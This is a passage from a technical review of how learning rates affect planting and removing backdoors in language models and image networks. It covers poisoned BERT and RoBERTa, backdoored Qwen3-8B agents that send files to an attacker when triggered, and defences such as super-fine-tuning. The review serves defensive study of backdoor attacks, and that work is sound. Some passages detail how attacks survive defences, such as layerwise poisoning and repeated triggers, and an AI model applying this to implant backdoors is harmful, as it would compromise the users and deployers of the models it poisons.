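In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Zhu, Qin and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model, to classify text from poisoned datasets. (They are a different team from the Zhu and colleagues who fine-tuned backdoored image networks.) The model first learned the ordinary task while mostly ignoring the trigger, which they called the moderate-fitting stage, and then learned the trigger too, in the overfitting stage. As a defence, the researchers tried to keep the model in the first stage by reducing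 the learning rate, the number of epochs or the trainable capacity.

The table gives their results for ten epochs on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that the model labels as positive or negative. One attack adds a fixed sentence to the text, and the other rewrites the text in the style of the Bible.

| Learning rate | Added sentence: clean accuracy | Added sentence: ASR | Biblical style: clean accuracy | Biblical style: ASR |
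|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 94.78% | 100% | 94.23% | 86.18% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 94.89% | 99.89% | 94.45% | 77.85% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 93.03% | 94.08% | 93.30% | 61.18% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 91.60% | 60.75% | 91.76% | 42.21% |

The two stages are visible here, but the defence is weaker than the claim that such attacks "can be easily defended against" suggests. With the learning rate cut 40-fold, the added sentence still works three times out of five. The cut also lowers clean accuracy by about three points, which means the model makes about 60% more mistakes on ordinary sentences. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, lower rates and fewer epochs did little against a trigger that rewrites the sentence structure. Zhu, Qin and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changes news texts so much that the model learns the trigger easily.

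They also found the same order of learning without an attack. They mixed the 6,920 film-review sentences with 464 news articles and trained one model on both tasks. When they lowered the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, accuracy fell from 94.23% to 91.93% on the reviews and from 93.05% to 69.13% on the news. A low learning rate therefore hinders the learning of rare patterns in general, so a defender who relies on it may also keep the model from learning legitimate skills that are rare in the training data.

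With images, the network may learn the trigger first. Li and colleagues reported in 2021 that the loss on poisoned images falls much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few epochs. Zhu, Qin and colleagues found the opposite for a patch trigger when they trained VGG16, an image network, on poisoned CIFAR-10 at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. They suggest that their network learned the ordinary task sooner because it had already been trained on ImageNet. Training for only five epochs at this rate cut the patch's ASR sharply and lowered accuracy somewhat. Neither the lower rate nor the shorter training worked against a blended trigger.

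In the toy model with one trigger weight, the network can learn the trigger either before or after the ordinary feature. At the start of training, when both weights are zero, the curvature along the trigger weight is pt²/4, where p is the fraction of images poisoned and t is the strength of the trigger. With 10% of the images poisoned and t = 10, this curvature is 2.5, compared with 0.25 along the ordinary weight, so the network learns the trigger first. With t = 2, it is 0.1, and the network learns the trigger second. If real networks behave similarly, a low learning rate prevents them from learning faint or rare triggers but not conspicuous ones.

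### Rate, steps and total movement

Zhu, Qin and colleagues treat a lower learning rate and fewer epochs as roughly interchangeable. Some of their runs with the added sentence happen to have the same product of learning rate and epochs, so comparing those runs can test this.

| Rate × epochs | Training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 93.03% | 94.08% |
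| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 93.03% | 86.95% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 91.60% | 60.75% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 epoch at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 90.77% | 35.20% |

The product of learning rate and number of epochs predicts clean accuracy to within a percentage point. It predicts attack success rate (ASR) less well, because in both pairs the backdoor is stronger after many small steps than after a few large ones. These results suggest that a defender would do better to reduce the number of epochs than the learning rate. But there are only two pairs, and the paper has no error bars, so the difference in ASR could partly be due to chance.

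The third defence, reducing capacity, may partly be a learning-rate effect. Zhu, Qin and colleagues freeze RoBERTa's own weights and train a small add-on. They compute all the add-on's weights as V = Ph, where h is a short vector and P is a large trainable matrix. When they shortened h from 32 numbers to 4, the ASR of a trigger made of nonsense words fell from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. That ASR is close to the model's ordinary error rate, so almost none of the backdoor remained. With the added sentence as the trigger and another kind of add-on, the ASR was still 42.21% even when h was a single number.

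Zhu, Qin and colleagues attribute the effect to the add-on's lower capacity. But P is trainable, so V can take any value even if h is a single nonzero number. Shortening h slows the add-on's learning but doesn't restrict what it can learn. If g is the gradient with respect to V, a step of plain gradient descent on P changes V by −η‖h‖²g. With every entry of h at 0.5, ‖h‖² is 8 for 32 numbers and 0.25 for one, so the same learning rate moves the add-on's weights 1/32 as far. The researchers kept the rate at 3 × 10⁻⁴ for all lengths of h. Raising the rate for shorter h would show whether capacity has an effect of its own.

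### Backdoored agents at different rates

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed learning-rate sweep on a recent language model. Huang, Puri and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, which they ran as an agent that carries out tasks by calling tools. The trigger might be a request in French, a user in the city of Miaoli or a connection from a certain range of IP addresses, and it makes the agent do something the user never asked for, such as sending a file to the attacker. Half of the training examples carried the trigger, far more than in most poisoning experiments, and training ran for four epochs, or about 3,900 steps.

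For some models they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. At the rank they used, 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers in a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, instead of 16.8 million. The table gives ASR and utility for three backdoors planted with LoRA. Utility is the share of 26 ordinary tasks that the agent completes. The original model completes between 50% and 69%, depending on the set of tasks.

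| LoRA learning rate | French, creates calendar event | IP range, sends file | Miaoli, sends file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | ASR 100%, utility 65% | ASR 35%, utility 77% | ASR 100%, utility 81% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | ASR 100%, utility 4% | ASR 100%, utility 27% | ASR 100%, utility 73% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | ASR 100%, utility 0% | ASR 100%, utility 4% | ASR 100%, utility 0% |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | ASR 100%, utility 8% | ASR 50%, utility 8% | ASR 100%, utility 8% |
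| 3 × 10⁻³ | ASR 69%, utility 0% | ASR 32%, utility 4% | ASR 88%, utility 12% |

All three outcomes of the parabola appear here, but the learning rates that separate them depend on the trigger. The IP backdoor is only half learned at a rate that fully installs the other two. Agents learn even less at lower rates, and two other backdoors had an ASR of 0% at 3 × 10⁻⁶. At 3 × 10⁻³, the top of the range, the IP backdoor no longer works as a backdoor, since the agent sends the file in 32% of cases with the trigger and 37% without it. Huang and colleagues state in a caption that every installation reached an ASR of at least 95%, but their own results fall below that at several rates.

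An attacker who looks only at ASR could therefore choose 3 × 10⁻⁴ and publish an agent that can do almost nothing. But the learning rate alone does not explain the loss of utility. At this rate, Huang and colleagues planted five backdoors with examples from a set of tasks called DailyLife and eight with banking and office tasks. Utility was 0% to 4% for all five DailyLife backdoors and 55% to 88% for the other eight.

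The DailyLife training data seem to be part of the problem. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless DailyLife examples alone, utility also fell to 0%, because the model never marked the end of its reasoning, so the software could not find its tool calls. They blame the lack of variety in the training tasks, which had only eight templates. A high learning rate probably makes a model overfit such narrow data faster, with or without a backdoor.

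They also swept the learning rate while training all the weights. Training at 10⁻⁶ implanted none of the seven backdoors, while at about 10⁻⁵ ASR was close to its maximum. LoRA seems to need a higher rate for the same effect, since the IP backdoor's ASR was still 35% with LoRA at 3 × 10⁻⁵. A learning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which weights were trained.

Utility fell and then rose again as the full-weight learning rate increased. For the French backdoor it was 77% at 10⁻⁵, 4% at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 38% at 10⁻⁴ (elsewhere in the paper the last figure is at least 62%). For the IP backdoor it went from 62% to 0% and back to 62%. Huang and colleagues trained each model only once and can't rule out that the dip came from unstable runs. The dip is at 3 × 10⁻⁵, the default rate for the rest of their experiments.

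Unlike the RoBERTa classifiers, the Qwen3-8B agents could already do the ordinary tasks before the poisoned training began, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ the defender gets a harmless agent mainly because the training has changed so little. Lowering the rate is a useful defence only if the model still learns what the defender wanted to teach it.

### How many poisoned examples each rate requires

Souly and colleagues studied how many poisoned examples a backdoor requires at each learning rate. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch, usually at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, to comply with harmful requests only if the trigger was present. The attack could reach a high success rate at a range of learning rates, but lower learning rates required more poisoned examples.

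They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's paid service to answer in German after a trigger. For the learning rate, the service lets customers set only a multiplier on a base value that OpenAI does not publish. With 1,000 training examples in total and one example per step, reaching an attack success rate above 80% took 20 poisoned examples at a multiplier of 16 and 90 at a multiplier of 1.

With a 16-fold cut in the learning rate, the attacker thus needed 4.5 times as many poisoned examples. If only the total movement on poisoned examples mattered, the attacker would have needed 320 examples at the lower rate. The model learned more per unit of movement when the steps were smaller, as in the matched RoBERTa runs. Both results fit the suspicion of Souly and colleagues that the number of successive poisoned steps matters in itself. Lowering the rate therefore gives a defender less protection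 than simple proportion would suggest.

The learning rate also has to be high enough when the model trains on the poisoned examples. Many training schedules lower it gradually to zero. Souly and colleagues compared a linear decrease from 5 × 10⁻⁵ with a constant rate. The decrease made little difference when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training, but it made the attack much less effective when they all came at the end.

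The training data contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests that the model should refuse. If 100 of each come at the end of a run of 10,000 examples, they make up the last 2% of training, where the learning rate averages 1% of its starting value, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. Two runs with the same data and nominal learning rate can therefore differ in whether the model learns the backdoor.

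In one experiment, the learning rate made little difference. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from three points in its original schedule, using batches made up entirely of poisoned text. The model learned to switch to German within about four batches, both at the schedule's lowest rate and at the higher rates used at earlier points, though the results were noisier at the earliest point. Even the lowest rate was presumably high enough for the model to learn the backdoor from such concentrated poison.

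### Why BackWeak uses a low rate

*BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) recommends a very low learning rate for planting a backdoor, apparently the opposite of everything above, but its attack has a different goal. It targets knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns to imitate a large teacher network. The attacker publishes a backdoored teacher, and the victim uses it to train a student on clean images. The attack works only if the student inherits the backdoor without ever seeing the trigger in training.

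The trigger hardly affects an ordinary network. It shifts each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, and a clean CIFAR-10 teacher gives the attacker's label to only 4.89% of the altered images. Wang and Zhao first trained a clean teacher at a learning rate of 0.01, then froze its last layer and fine-tuned the rest with 30% of the images poisoned. The table gives the ASR of the teacher and of students trained by two distillation methods. In one, the student copies the teacher's internal features, and in the other, it copies the relations the teacher finds between images.

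| Fine-tuning rate | Teacher | Student, features | Student, relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100% | 4.06% | 4.33% |
| 10⁻³ | 100% | 13.43% | 7.89% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 99.87% | 98.67% | 98.53% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.25% | 98.54% | 98.86% |

The teacher learns the backdoor trigger at every learning rate, though slightly less well at the lowest. The low rate helps the backdoor pass from teacher to student but doesn't help the teacher learn it, so this result doesn't conflict with the other experiments.

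The teacher can learn even at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ because it trains for about 29,000 steps. The attacker holds half of CIFAR-10, or 25,000 images, and trains on them for 150 epochs in batches of 128. The rate is "very small" only compared with the original training. Learning rates also aren't comparable between optimizers. Adam at 10⁻⁶ gave nearly the same teacher attack success rate as SGD at 10⁻⁴.

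Wang and Zhao suppose that at a high learning rate the teacher learns the trigger as a separate rule that doesn't affect its outputs on clean images, so a student that sees only clean images has no trace of the trigger to copy. At a low rate, they think, the trigger gets mixed with the ordinary features and leaves slight traces in the teacher's outputs on clean images. The teacher's clean accuracy fits this account, since it drops from 91.17% at a rate of 10⁻² to 87.17% at 10⁻⁴. A more direct test would compare the probabilities that the teachers assign to the attacker's class on clean images.

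They also describe the effect of a high learning rate as a "sharp, localized" distortion. "Sharp" here refers to how abruptly the model's answer changes as the image changes, not to the curvature of the loss, which a high learning rate tends to reduce.

### Training from scratch

All of these experiments vary the learning rate on an already trained network, which has learned part of what the ordinary task requires. They don't show whether a high learning rate makes a network trained from random weights more or less likely to rely on a shortcut such as a trigger.

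Karim and colleagues did train their image networks from scratch, and the ASR rose while the learning rate was still 0.01. By Cohen and colleagues' approximate formula, that rate is too high for networks as sharp as the finished ones. The networks apparently learned the trigger before they could become that sharp. If so, they did not need their final sharpness to learn the backdoor. Keeping the rate at 0.01 throughout training would be an easy way to test this.

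## The learning rate when clean fine-tuning is used to remove a backdoor

A low learning rate makes it harder to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning on clean data, because the weights stay close to their backdoored values. When a defender has to train on poisoned data, a low rate helps instead, because the network learns less of the trigger. Raising the rate during clean fine-tuning removes many backdoors that survive ordinary fine-tuning, but at some point it also damages clean accuracy. The gap between a rate high enough to remove the backdoor and one that damages accuracy varies a lot between image classifiers and language models.

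### Why small steps leave a backdoor in place

Zhu and colleagues attributed the near-zero gradients in their Blended network to the small error that a backdoored network makes on clean images. With the logistic loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. The slope is 0.5 for an image with p = 0.5, but only 0.001 for one with p = 0.999. After a long training run, p is close to 1 for most training images.

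Small gradients limit how far the weights can move. After k steps of plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the weights have moved by at most ηkG, where G is the largest gradient norm during those steps. An epoch of CIFAR-10 in batches of 256 takes 196 steps. If G = 0.01, the weights can move by at most 0.02 in 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, but by up to 0.2 in a single epoch at 0.1.

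If this explanation is right, clean data that are new to the network should weaken a backdoor faster, because they produce larger errors and so larger gradients. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) found this effect in image classifiers that the owner keeps updating. They rotated images of digits or changed the colours of photographs a little more before each update. The larger the change from one update to the next, the fewer updates the backdoor survived.

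Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, saw a similar effect when they moved backdoored networks to a new task. They planted a BadNets backdoor in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. The ASR was 37.8% after one epoch and stayed around 20% after twenty. However, they also replaced the network's last layer, which removes the link between the trigger and the attacker's class, so the larger gradients may have caused only part of the effect.

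### Fine-tuning at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.1

A backdoor is hardest to remove by clean fine-tuning when the network already performs the right task, because it then learns almost nothing from the clean data. To test this case, Sha and colleagues trained PreActResNet18 networks with a poisoning rate of 10%, using BadNets, Blended, WaNet and two other attacks. They then fine-tuned all the weights with SGD at three learning rates.

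| Learning rate | Epochs | Rate × epochs | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | ASR still high |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | fades gradually |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | gone |

Clean accuracy fell as the learning rate rose, but Sha and colleagues show this only as curves and don't give figures for the drop at each rate.

They conclude that backdoors are very sensitive to the learning rate. The third column suggests a simpler reading, that only the total distance the weights move matters. A hundred epochs at 0.001 and one epoch at 0.1 have the same product of learning rate and epochs, and both remove the backdoor. The run that fails has a tenth of that product. If this reading is right, a defender could remove the backdoor with small steps by training for more epochs.

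A large learning rate may also move the weights out of a sharp minimum that a small one would leave them in. Weights leave a minimum of curvature λ only if the learning rate exceeds about 2/λ. Karim and colleagues report largest eigenvalues of 715.5 for a Blended network and 20.1 for a benign one, which would put the limits at about 0.003 and 0.1. A rate of 0.001 is below both limits. A rate of 0.1 is far above the first and about equal to the second, so it would push the weights out of the backdoored minimum but might let them settle in a flatter one. This is speculative, because the eigenvalues come from other networks and may not describe the clean loss.

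A long run at a low learning rate would help distinguish the two explanations. If removal depends on how far the weights move, 1,000 epochs at 0.0001 should weaken the backdoor about as much as 100 epochs at 0.001. If the weights have to jump out of a loss valley, the extra epochs should make little difference.

Sha and colleagues also leave unclear which learning rate they used for what they call conventional fine-tuning. They define it as fine-tuning at the original training rate. They give that rate as 0.001 when describing the set-up, but their comparison of learning rates implies 0.0001. The Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 still had an ASR of 97.8% after 100 epochs of this fine-tuning, which looks more like the 0.0001 row of the table than the 0.001 row.

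### Super-fine-tuning

High learning rates remove backdoors and low ones preserve accuracy, so Sha and colleagues alternate between them. Their schedule, called super-fine-tuning, uses a base rate of 0.0003, a first maximum of 0.1 and a second maximum of 0.001.

1. For the first ten epochs, the learning rate rises linearly from 0.0003 to 0.1, drops back to 0.0003, and repeats the cycle.
2. For the remaining epochs, it moves between 0.0003 and 0.001.

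The learning rate peaks in the first phase are supposed to make the network forget the trigger, and the troughs are supposed to let it recover its normal performance. The second phase is meant to reduce overfitting.

On the Blended network that had resisted conventional fine-tuning, this schedule cut the ASR from 99.8% to 8.1% and left clean accuracy at about 93.7%. In most experiments, accuracy had not dropped even after the first epoch. Sha and colleagues report three different final ASRs (0.9%, 6.9% and 7.3%) for what appears to be the same test on a BadNets network, all far below the 95.4% before removal.

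They regard 8.1% as the level expected from clean images. This would be right if the test included images that belong to the attacker's class, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. If it excluded them, as is usual, a clean network with 93.7% accuracy would misclassify under 1% of the images as that class. Another of their runs with the same attack ended at 4.4%, well below a tenth, so they probably did exclude them. The 8.1% may then be a remnant of the backdoor, or the blended picture may have made the images harder to recognise.

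The experiment also assumes plenty of clean data, because Sha and colleagues fine-tuned on a clean copy of the entire training set. A defender with 50,000 clean images could train a new network instead, although super-fine-tuning is much faster. It takes a few epochs, while the original training took 200. The results with less data are better evidence of the method's value to a defender who cannot train a new network.

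With 20% of the clean images, super-fine-tuning still lowered the ASR of the Blended backdoor to 4.4%, but with 10% the ASR was 95.4%. Raising the first maximum from 0.1 to 0.3 made the method work again with 10% of the data. For a Blended backdoor on CIFAR-100, the higher maximum reduced the ASR from 98.8% to 0.4%. It also lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of the Blended network was 91.9% with a maximum of 0.1 and 88.1% with 0.3. The network therefore made almost 50% more mistakes, though Sha and colleagues call the drop small. They recommend 0.1 for defenders with plenty of clean data and 0.3 for those with less.

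Surprisingly, halving the data turns a nearly complete success into a nearly complete failure, possibly because there are fewer training steps. If the batch size stays at 256, the ten epochs of the first phase contain about 390 steps with 20% of CIFAR-10 and 195 with 10%. The learning rate averages about 0.05 over a cycle with a maximum of 0.1, and about 0.15 with a maximum of 0.3.

| Clean data | First maximum | Steps in first phase | Average rate × steps | Backdoor |
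|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 390 | 20 | mostly gone |
| 10% | 0.1 | 195 | 10 | survives |
| 10% | 0.3 | 195 | 29 | mostly gone |

Fine-tuning on the smaller data set may therefore have failed only because it ran for fewer steps. Sha and colleagues also set a "number of iterations" to 500 without saying what it counts. If it is the length of one cycle, the run with 10% of the data would have entered the second phase before its learning rate reached 0.1. Doubling the length of the first phase would test this explanation with little extra compute, and it might spare the defender the loss of accuracy that comes with a maximum learning rate of 0.3.

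Some indirect evidence suggests that super-fine-tuning moves the network to a different kind of solution. Sha and colleagues tried to guess from the outputs of a BadNets network whether a given image had been in its training set. They guessed right 61.8% of the time before super-fine-tuning and 56.9% afterwards, even though the fine-tuning reused the same images. They suspect the network now fits its training images less tightly, as one would expect after large steps.

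### What Theorem 4.3 proves

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that clean fine-tuning must eventually remove a backdoor, and that a high initial rate speeds this up. Let L_c be the loss on clean data and L_p the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label. Poisoned training minimises the mixture

αL_p + (1 − α)L_c

where α is the poisoning rate. Call the resulting weights θ_mix, and call the weights that minimise the clean loss alone θ*. Fine-tuning on clean data starts at θ_mix and should end at θ*.

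The argument assumes that both losses are strongly convex. A loss L is strongly convex if there is a number σ > 0 such that, for any two settings θ₁ and θ₂ of the weights,

(∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)) · (θ₁ − θ₂) ≥ σ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

This means the curvature is at least σ in every direction at every point, so the loss surface is a bowl with one minimum and no flat directions. Below, σ_c is the smallest curvature of the clean loss, and σ_p and γ_p are the smallest and largest curvature of the poisoned loss.

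A lemma limits how far the poisoning can have displaced the weights:

‖θ_mix − θ*‖ ≤ α‖∇L_p(θ*)‖ / (ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_c)

Theorem 4.3 then states that SGD on clean data, with a learning rate of 1/(σ_c t) at step t, comes within a distance ε of θ* after

αγ_p / (ε(ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_c))

steps. With σ_c = σ_p = 1, γ_p = 20 and ε = 0.1, this gives 20 steps at a poisoning rate of 10% and two steps at 1%. Heavier poisoning displaces the weights further, so they take longer to return.

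This schedule gives the fastest convergence (Corollary 4.4). The learning rate starts high and falls quickly. If σ_c is 1, it is 1 at the first step, 0.5 at the second and 0.1 at the tenth. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues take this as a reason to begin fine-tuning with a large rate and then lower it.

The proof contains errors that change the formula but not the conclusion that clean training leads back to θ* in a bowl-shaped loss. It takes an inequality from earlier work on SGD that holds for the squared distance to the minimum and applies it to the distance itself. With the squares restored, halving ε takes four times as many steps instead of twice as many. The last line of the proof also replaces the size of a gradient with γ_p, but a limit on curvature restricts the gradient only in proportion to the distance from the poisoned loss's minimum. Corollary 4.4 has no separate proof, and "fastest"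 can only refer to noisy gradients, because with exact gradients a suitable constant rate converges much faster than this schedule.

The assumption of strong convexity is a bigger problem, since deep networks violate it in at least two ways. First, a strongly convex loss has only one minimum, but swapping all the weights of two neurons in the same layer leaves the network's function unchanged, so every good solution has many equally good copies. Second, the clean loss may be flat in the direction that removes the backdoor. This happens in the toy model with one trigger weight if the trigger neuron does not respond to clean images. Then σ_c is zero and the learning rate 1/(σ_c t) is undefined.

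Strong convexity thus assumes that minimizing the clean loss moves every weight back towards its clean value. Removal by fine-tuning is uncertain because this may not hold in a backdoored network, and Theorem 4.3 can't show whether it does.

Experiments by the same team contradict one of the theorem's predictions. According to the formula, more poison should always make a backdoor last longer if only α changes and the two losses have equal smallest curvature. In real networks, backdoors lasted longer as the poisoning rate rose from zero, but beyond a certain rate they became shorter-lived, until they no longer survived even one clean update. This happened with all three attacks and on both data sets. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

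### High rates in repeated updates

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues trained a small image network (ResNet-9) on half the training images, with 10% of them poisoned by BadNets, Blended or WaNet. They then updated the network 15 times on clean but gradually changing images, for five epochs each time. They counted how many updates the backdoor survived, meaning that its ASR stayed above 50%, and averaged the results over five networks.

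At the experiments' default learning rate of 0.01, which gave the best accuracy, backdoors weakened over several updates. Raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced the number of updates that backdoors survived to zero for every attack. But accuracy after 15 updates also fell, from 99% to 91% on handwritten digits and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR-10. A constant rate of 0.5 is therefore much too high to be usable on CIFAR-10.

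They then tried a schedule called slanted triangular learning rates, which comes from work on language models. Within each update, the rate rises linearly from 0 to 0.5 and then falls linearly to 0. In most cases, one update removed the backdoor. After 15 updates, accuracy was still 99% on the digits and 91% on CIFAR-10.

The triangular schedule averages a learning rate of 0.25, half the constant rate, but it lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about one percentage point, while the constant rate lowers it by 32. Most of the damage at 0.5 must therefore come from stopping while the steps are still large. At a high rate, the weights bounce around above the bottom of the loss valley, and they can settle only when the rate comes down. Nothing in the clean data leads them back to the backdoor as they settle. For a defender, the final learning rate may matter more for accuracy than the highest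 rate used.

A maximum learning rate of 0.5 harmed Li, Bhagoji and colleagues' network less than a maximum of 0.3 harmed Sha and colleagues' network with 10% of the data. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Li, Bhagoji and colleagues used a different network, a batch size of 512 and presumably about 25,000 images per update. How high the maximum can go seems to depend on how much clean data the defender has to repair the damage.

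Li, Bhagoji and colleagues also increased the number of epochs per update from 5 to 20, which helped only a little. They conclude that raising the learning rate is much more efficient, and suspect that the weights get trapped in local minima during long runs at a low rate. That would favour the view that large steps have an effect that many small steps do not. But they multiplied the epochs by only four and the learning rate by up to a hundred, so the result would have been much the same if the defence depended only on the total distance the weights move.

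### BERT backdoors between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴

In research on language models, the learning rate first drew attention as a problem for attackers. Many people download a pretrained model such as BERT and fine-tune it for their own task, so an attacker who plants a backdoor in the model needs it to survive fine-tuning. Kurita, Michel and Neubig showed in 2020 that a backdoor can survive, but also found that a higher learning rate could remove it. *Red Alarm* (2021) showed that an attacker who plants the backdoor during pretraining does not need to know the victim's task.

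The method of Kurita and colleagues, RIPPLe, tries to arrange the weights so that clean fine-tuning doesn't work against the backdoor. A little calculus suggests why a higher rate defeats it. Let g_c and g_p be the gradients of the clean and the poisoned loss, and H_p the Hessian of the poisoned loss. One clean step of gradient descent changes the poisoned loss by approximately

−η g_c·g_p + ½η² g_cᵀH_p g_c

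RIPPLe adds a penalty to the poisoned training whenever the inner product g_c·g_p is negative, to keep the first term from raising the poisoned loss. The penalty does not address the second term, which grows with the square of the learning rate. If the rate goes from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 7 × 10⁻⁵, the first term becomes 3.5 times as large and the second about 12 times. The formula is only a rough guide for BERT, because its usual optimizer, Adam, rescales the gradient. But it shows that an attack designed for small steps is not guaranteed to survive larger ones.

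In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in BERT at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, with meaningless word fragments such as "cf" as triggers. They then fine-tuned the model for three epochs on clean film reviews (SST-2) at different learning rates. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, all the backdoors still worked. They began to fade at 5 × 10⁻⁵, the top of the normal range for BERT, and at 7 × 10⁻⁵ the attack success rate was below 50% for both RIPPLe and plain BadNets-style poisoning.

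Li, Song and colleagues then designed an attack to withstand higher learning rates. Fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers of BERT, and ordinary poisoning also mainly affects those layers. Their layerwise attack therefore computes the poisoned loss from the output of every layer, which trains the lower layers to respond to the trigger as well. The table shows the results on SST-2 after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

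| Attack | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 92.5% |
| Plain poisoning | 12.0% | 90.4% |
| RIPPLe | 18.0% | 91.0% |
| Layerwise | 56.5% | 89.5% |

A model without a backdoor mistakenly gives 8.9% of the sentences the attacker's label, so little of the backdoor from plain poisoning remains at this learning rate. The layerwise backdoor still works more than half the time. Since the lower layers move little in total even at high learning rates, its survival is further evidence that a backdoor persists where fine-tuning barely moves the weights.

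The poisoned models are 1.5 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the clean one. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the higher rate, because Li, Song and colleagues don't list the accuracy of the same models after fine-tuning at 2 × 10⁻⁵. They stopped at 10⁻⁴ because BERT no longer learned the task properly above that rate. The useful range for a defender is therefore narrow, from about 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, which is less than a factor of two. Image networks can be fine-tuned with peak rates hundreds of times higher than their usual rate.

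Even within that range, the outcome depends on the data. On two email datasets, fine-tuning at 5 × 10⁻⁵ left plain poisoning with an ASR of 82.1% on Lingspam but only 33.6% on Enron. The models' F1 scores, which reflect both missed spam and false alarms, were 99.4% and 98.2% respectively, against 99.5% and 99.0% for clean models. Lingspam is much smaller, so three epochs on it contain far fewer steps. As with super-fine-tuning on 10% of CIFAR-10, a defender who only looks at the learning rate could miss that fine-tuning has hardly changed the model.

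A low ASR may also understate how much of the backdoor remains. Li, Song and colleagues poisoned BERT with SST-2 sentences, then fine-tuned it at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ on IMDB, whose film reviews average 230 words. With one trigger in each review, the ASR of plain poisoning was 11.0%, close to the 8.6% of a clean model. With ten triggers, it was 37.0%. The high learning rate had weakened the model's response to the trigger without erasing it, so an attacker could compensate by repeating the trigger.

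### Higher rates in large language models

In recent work on larger models, clean data alone often do very little to remove a backdoor, and researchers add examples that carry a known trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some backdoors, for example, made the model switch to French or German, or write only in capitals. To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model to continue normally after its trigger, which appeared in 1% of the texts. They then checked whether the other backdoors had weakened too.

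In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, although the training texts never contained the French trigger. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers, for the same 20 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, left all the backdoors intact. With batches of 1,024 texts of 4,096 tokens, those 20 steps cover about 84 million tokens, so the backdoors' survival was not due to a shortage of clean data.

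Bouger and colleagues then varied the learning rate while removing either the French backdoor or one that makes the model write about positive situations. In both cases, the average ASR of the other backdoors fell steadily as the learning rate rose. They had already found that removing one backdoor tends to leave another working until the changes in the model's activations are similar enough to those from removing the other directly, at which point it fails abruptly. A higher learning rate brings the model to that point in fewer steps. But all the runs had the same length, so a longer run at a lower rate might work just as well.

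They report the loss of accuracy only for the standard rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, where it is negligible. The backdoored Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 62.4% after removal of the French backdoor and 62.7% after removal of the positive one. They don't report these scores for higher rates, so the highest usable rate for this model is unknown. They also don't report the clean control at higher rates, so a high enough rate might weaken the backdoors even without any known trigger in the data.

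The result may also depend on the triggers being similar. All eight consist of three unusual words, so the model may simply have learned to ignore such phrases. When Bouger and colleagues replaced the positive backdoor's trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor hardly affected the positive one, although removing the positive backdoor still noticeably affected the French one. They did not test whether a higher learning rate helps when the triggers are dissimilar, the case that would matter most to a defender facing an unknown attacker.

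Huang and colleagues used a related method on their backdoored Qwen3-8B agents. They planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the agent to carry out the user's task normally when that trigger appeared. In 21 of 22 runs, the ASR of the original backdoor ended below 5%, and utility fell by about four percentage points. All removal runs used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, which they had chosen because it planted backdoors most reliably in an earlier search. A different rate might therefore remove the original backdoor equally well and preserve more utility.

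## Sharpness-aware minimization on poisoned and on clean data

A high learning rate moves the weights further at each step. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) can do the same, because it takes the gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher and applies it to the original weights. Training with SAM on data that includes poisoned images produces a stronger backdoor than ordinary training does, but fine-tuning with SAM on only clean images removes most of the backdoors that survive ordinary fine-tuning.

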